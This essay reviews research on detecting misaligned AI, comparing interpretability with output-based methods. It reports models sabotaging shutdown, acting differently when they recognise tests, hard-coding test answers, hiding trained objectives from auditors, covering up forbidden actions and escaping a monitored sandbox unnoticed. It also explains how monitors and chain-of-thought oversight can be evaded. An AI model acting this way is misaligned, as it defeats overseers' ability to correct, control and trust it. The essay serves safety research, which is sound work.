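*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) defines measurement errors and changes of mechanism as different interventions on a known graph of causes and effects between variables. Suppose a thermometer reads 40°C in a room that is normally at 20°C. If the thermometer is faulty, the butter on the table stays solid. If the thermometer is working and the heating is stuck on, the butter melts, as it normally does at 40°C, and the unusual mechanism is the one linking the heating controls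 to the room's temperature. To apply this definition to a neural network, someone would first have to decide which variables belong in the graph.

The answer can even depend on how one writes the same computation. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with 20 input bits. It outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1, and a backdoor also makes it output 1 if the first 19 bits are all 1. The backdoor condition holds for about one random input in 500,000, so a detector would easily notice when it is responsible for the output. But Read rewrote the formula so that every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. The rewritten formula gives the same outputs, yet no single gate does anything rare when the backdoor is active. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a detector could rewrite such a formula before checking it,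 but they do not have a general method.

Erik's practical reply is that researchers can collect many examples in which people agree that the mechanisms differ, and look for detectors that work on all of them. They can then make progress without a definition, and measure it without asking whether anyone understands the model. Erik concedes that the examples might all be poor substitutes for realistic cases. In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately trained the unusual behaviour into the model, whereas a deceptive model might first show such behaviour when it mattered.

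## Does looking inside a model beat studying its outputs?

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. They judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reproduced a model's activations using only a few features, but they couldn't tell from a better score what the autoencoder would be useful for. By December 2025, when they published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now want researchers to choose a task with a measurable result, such as uncovering a goal that someone else has trained into a model. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including rewriting the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail. On this view, no kind of explanation is better in itself, and a circuit diagram is worth having if it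 helps with the task more than a well-chosen prompt does.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into them.

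The researchers had to change the model's activations to do this, but they did not need to know how the model recognises a test. Many methods that look inside a model provide much less than a mechanistic explanation. Whether they beat studying outputs also depends on whether the goal is to find the cause of a behaviour, detect a bad output, or predict what the model will do on new inputs.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that people who demand results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The Google DeepMind team does not want ambitious research to stop, but would judge it, like any other research, by its results on real tasks.

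### Why the laboratories changed direction

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted from trying to explain networks fully to research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult to obtain, and the need for partial answers had grown. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also expects outputs to become less informative, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

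ARC still wants full explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI systems become broadly superhuman. Many of these methods depend on people recognising bad behaviour when someone points it out, but a sufficiently capable model might do things that nobody can evaluate. Even if developers detected the problem, they might have no good way to fix it. An explanation of why a model does well in training could predict where it will stop doing well. For example, it could show that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, and developers could then train the model to remove that condition.

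Christiano describes this as a backup plan. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. His argument conflicts less with the pragmatic view than it first seems to. Google DeepMind's team would turn to complicated methods once simple ones fail, but Christiano thinks there may be too little time left by then to develop them. Experiments in which simple methods do better today are therefore good evidence about which methods to use now, but they are weak evidence against developing complicated methods in advance, as ARC is doing.

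### Finding the cause of a behaviour

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. One possible cause was a drive to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind recreated the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

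| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that it might get a shutdown warning and must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

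When the model expected to be wiped, it allowed the shutdown every time, even though a survival drive should have been strongest then. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them.

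They found the cause by changing the prompt, without examining any activations, but they got the idea from Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever the model had received the advance warning and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress.

Their result depends on the exact wording of the instructions. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Its later *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Wording affected resistance there too, and models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

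A commenter on the Google DeepMind post interpreted the same results differently, suggesting that the model may well reason that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and comply only because an explicit order outweighs this reasoning. Such a model might still resist in a situation its instructions don't mention. The experiment is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is unsure of its priorities from one that avoids shutdown unless someone forbids it. To tell them apart by their outputs, researchers would need a situation in which the two behave differently, like the one Højmark and colleagues created by teaching models conflicting facts about their graders.

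### Finding a behaviour that nobody has described

Rajamanoharan and Nanda knew which behaviour they had to explain, but an auditor has to discover it first. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a language model about errors in the automated graders used in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data.

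The team that failed could only prompt the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Searching the training data by meaning worked well and didn't require looking inside the model, so the result doesn't show that looking inside is why the other teams succeeded.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded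 if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A steering vector pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations helped on the easier models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. But they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

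One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and government, and in 15 of 16 when a helper wrote texts for the model to continue. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No tool that examined activations helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the behaviour from there.

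These results may exaggerate the advantage of studying outputs. The text-continuation tool gained most of its lead on models trained on documents, perhaps because they had been trained to continue text. On the hardest models, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also failed to use some good internal evidence. When a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder displayed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same features.

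There is also a bias in the other direction, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model deliberately and narrowly, which leaves unusually readable traces in the activations. A behaviour that develops gradually over a long training run may be harder to find by looking inside the model.

### Detecting a bad output

A monitor can detect a bad output without knowing its cause. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who want something harmful. They compared two kinds of classifier on the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. One kind, a *linear probe*, takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer. The other uses only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier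 with a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts used kinds of *jailbreaks* (wording meant to trick a model into helping) that were absent from the training prompts. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

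The linear probe achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders discarded relevant information, since even a linear probe did worse when it used their reconstruction of the activations.

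This experiment shows that a detector can use a model's activations very effectively without explaining them in terms of meaningful parts. It compared two ways of reading activations, so it doesn't show that either is better than a classifier that reads only the prompt.

The autoencoders were useful for finding a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected the data, which also made the linear probe's task fairer. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without autoencoders could expose such accidental patterns about as well.

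In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) suggest why a good reconstruction score can be misleading. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

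Individual neurons have done somewhat better as ready-made detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that well-chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Labelled examples of harmful requests are easy to collect, but examples of a capable model secretly working against its developers are much harder to get, because nobody may have caught one doing so. Someone who can interpret a neuron can use it without such examples. Anomaly detectors need only examples of normal behaviour, but in EleutherAI's experiments they worked well on some tasks and badly on others.

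### Predicting outputs too rare to observe

Internal evidence should be most useful for predicting outputs that never appear in testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a comparison of methods that Hilton and Gabe Wu carried out at ARC on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a given word, such as "tree", first on random text, using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Hilton and Wu chose the words at random from those with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running each model about a billion times.

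The methods based on inputs and outputs used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare output more often than they normally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when its input begins with "oak", which happens one time in a million. If the experimenter makes half of the inputs begin with "oak", they appear 500,000 times as often as normal, so each "tree" counts as only 1/500,000 of an occurrence. In 1,000 runs, about 500 produce "tree". Together they count as 500/500,000, or 0.001, of an occurrence, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of one in a million.

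The best method based on internal values ran the model on ordinary inputs and split the activations of the last layer into two parts. Suppose the model outputs "tree" when a score is above 10, and each part of the activations contributes to the score:

| Run | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

None of the runs produces "tree". But if the two parts are independent, the 6 from the first run could equally well have occurred with the 5 from the second, for a score of 11. None of the other eight possible combinations exceeds 10, so the estimated probability is 1 in 9. Similarly, 100,000 runs provide 10 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

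Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the method that recombined activations. Both beat plain sampling, which amounts to guessing at such low probabilities. Hilton acknowledges that neither of the two leading methods fits its category neatly. The importance samplers chose their inputs using gradients, which depend on the calculations inside the network, while the supposedly internal method used only the last layer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about methods that use a network's deeper structure.

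Importance sampling also requires finding inputs that produce the rare output. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake newspapers from that year, but a mistake in them might let the model detect that they were fake. Testers who examined the model's internals might instead find three neurons that each check a different detail of the news, and work out that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. They would not need a convincing newspaper. Nobody has yet done this with a trained language model. ARC has since turned to networks with random weights, where its estimates beat sampling if the network is wide and shallow.

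### When models write less down

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and this reasoning also pointed Rajamanoharan and Nanda to the cause of shutdown resistance. But written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

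*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, says that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to.

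In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

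The trend may be hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. If so, making models more capable will also tend to make their written reasoning less complete.

This makes internal evidence more valuable, but not more reliable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

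The most direct substitute is to translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe activations in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

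Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's belief that it was being tested didn't appear in its outputs. Agents with the method also did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without access to that model's training data, which had helped the winning teams in Anthropic's earlier game.

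The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the activations and doesn't directly require it to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in their tests that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But they checked their findings about Claude by other methods, including changing the prompt and seeing how the model responded.

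Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. These tools can reveal a concern that appears in neither the model's actions nor its written reasoning, so they are useful even if they miss a good deal. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
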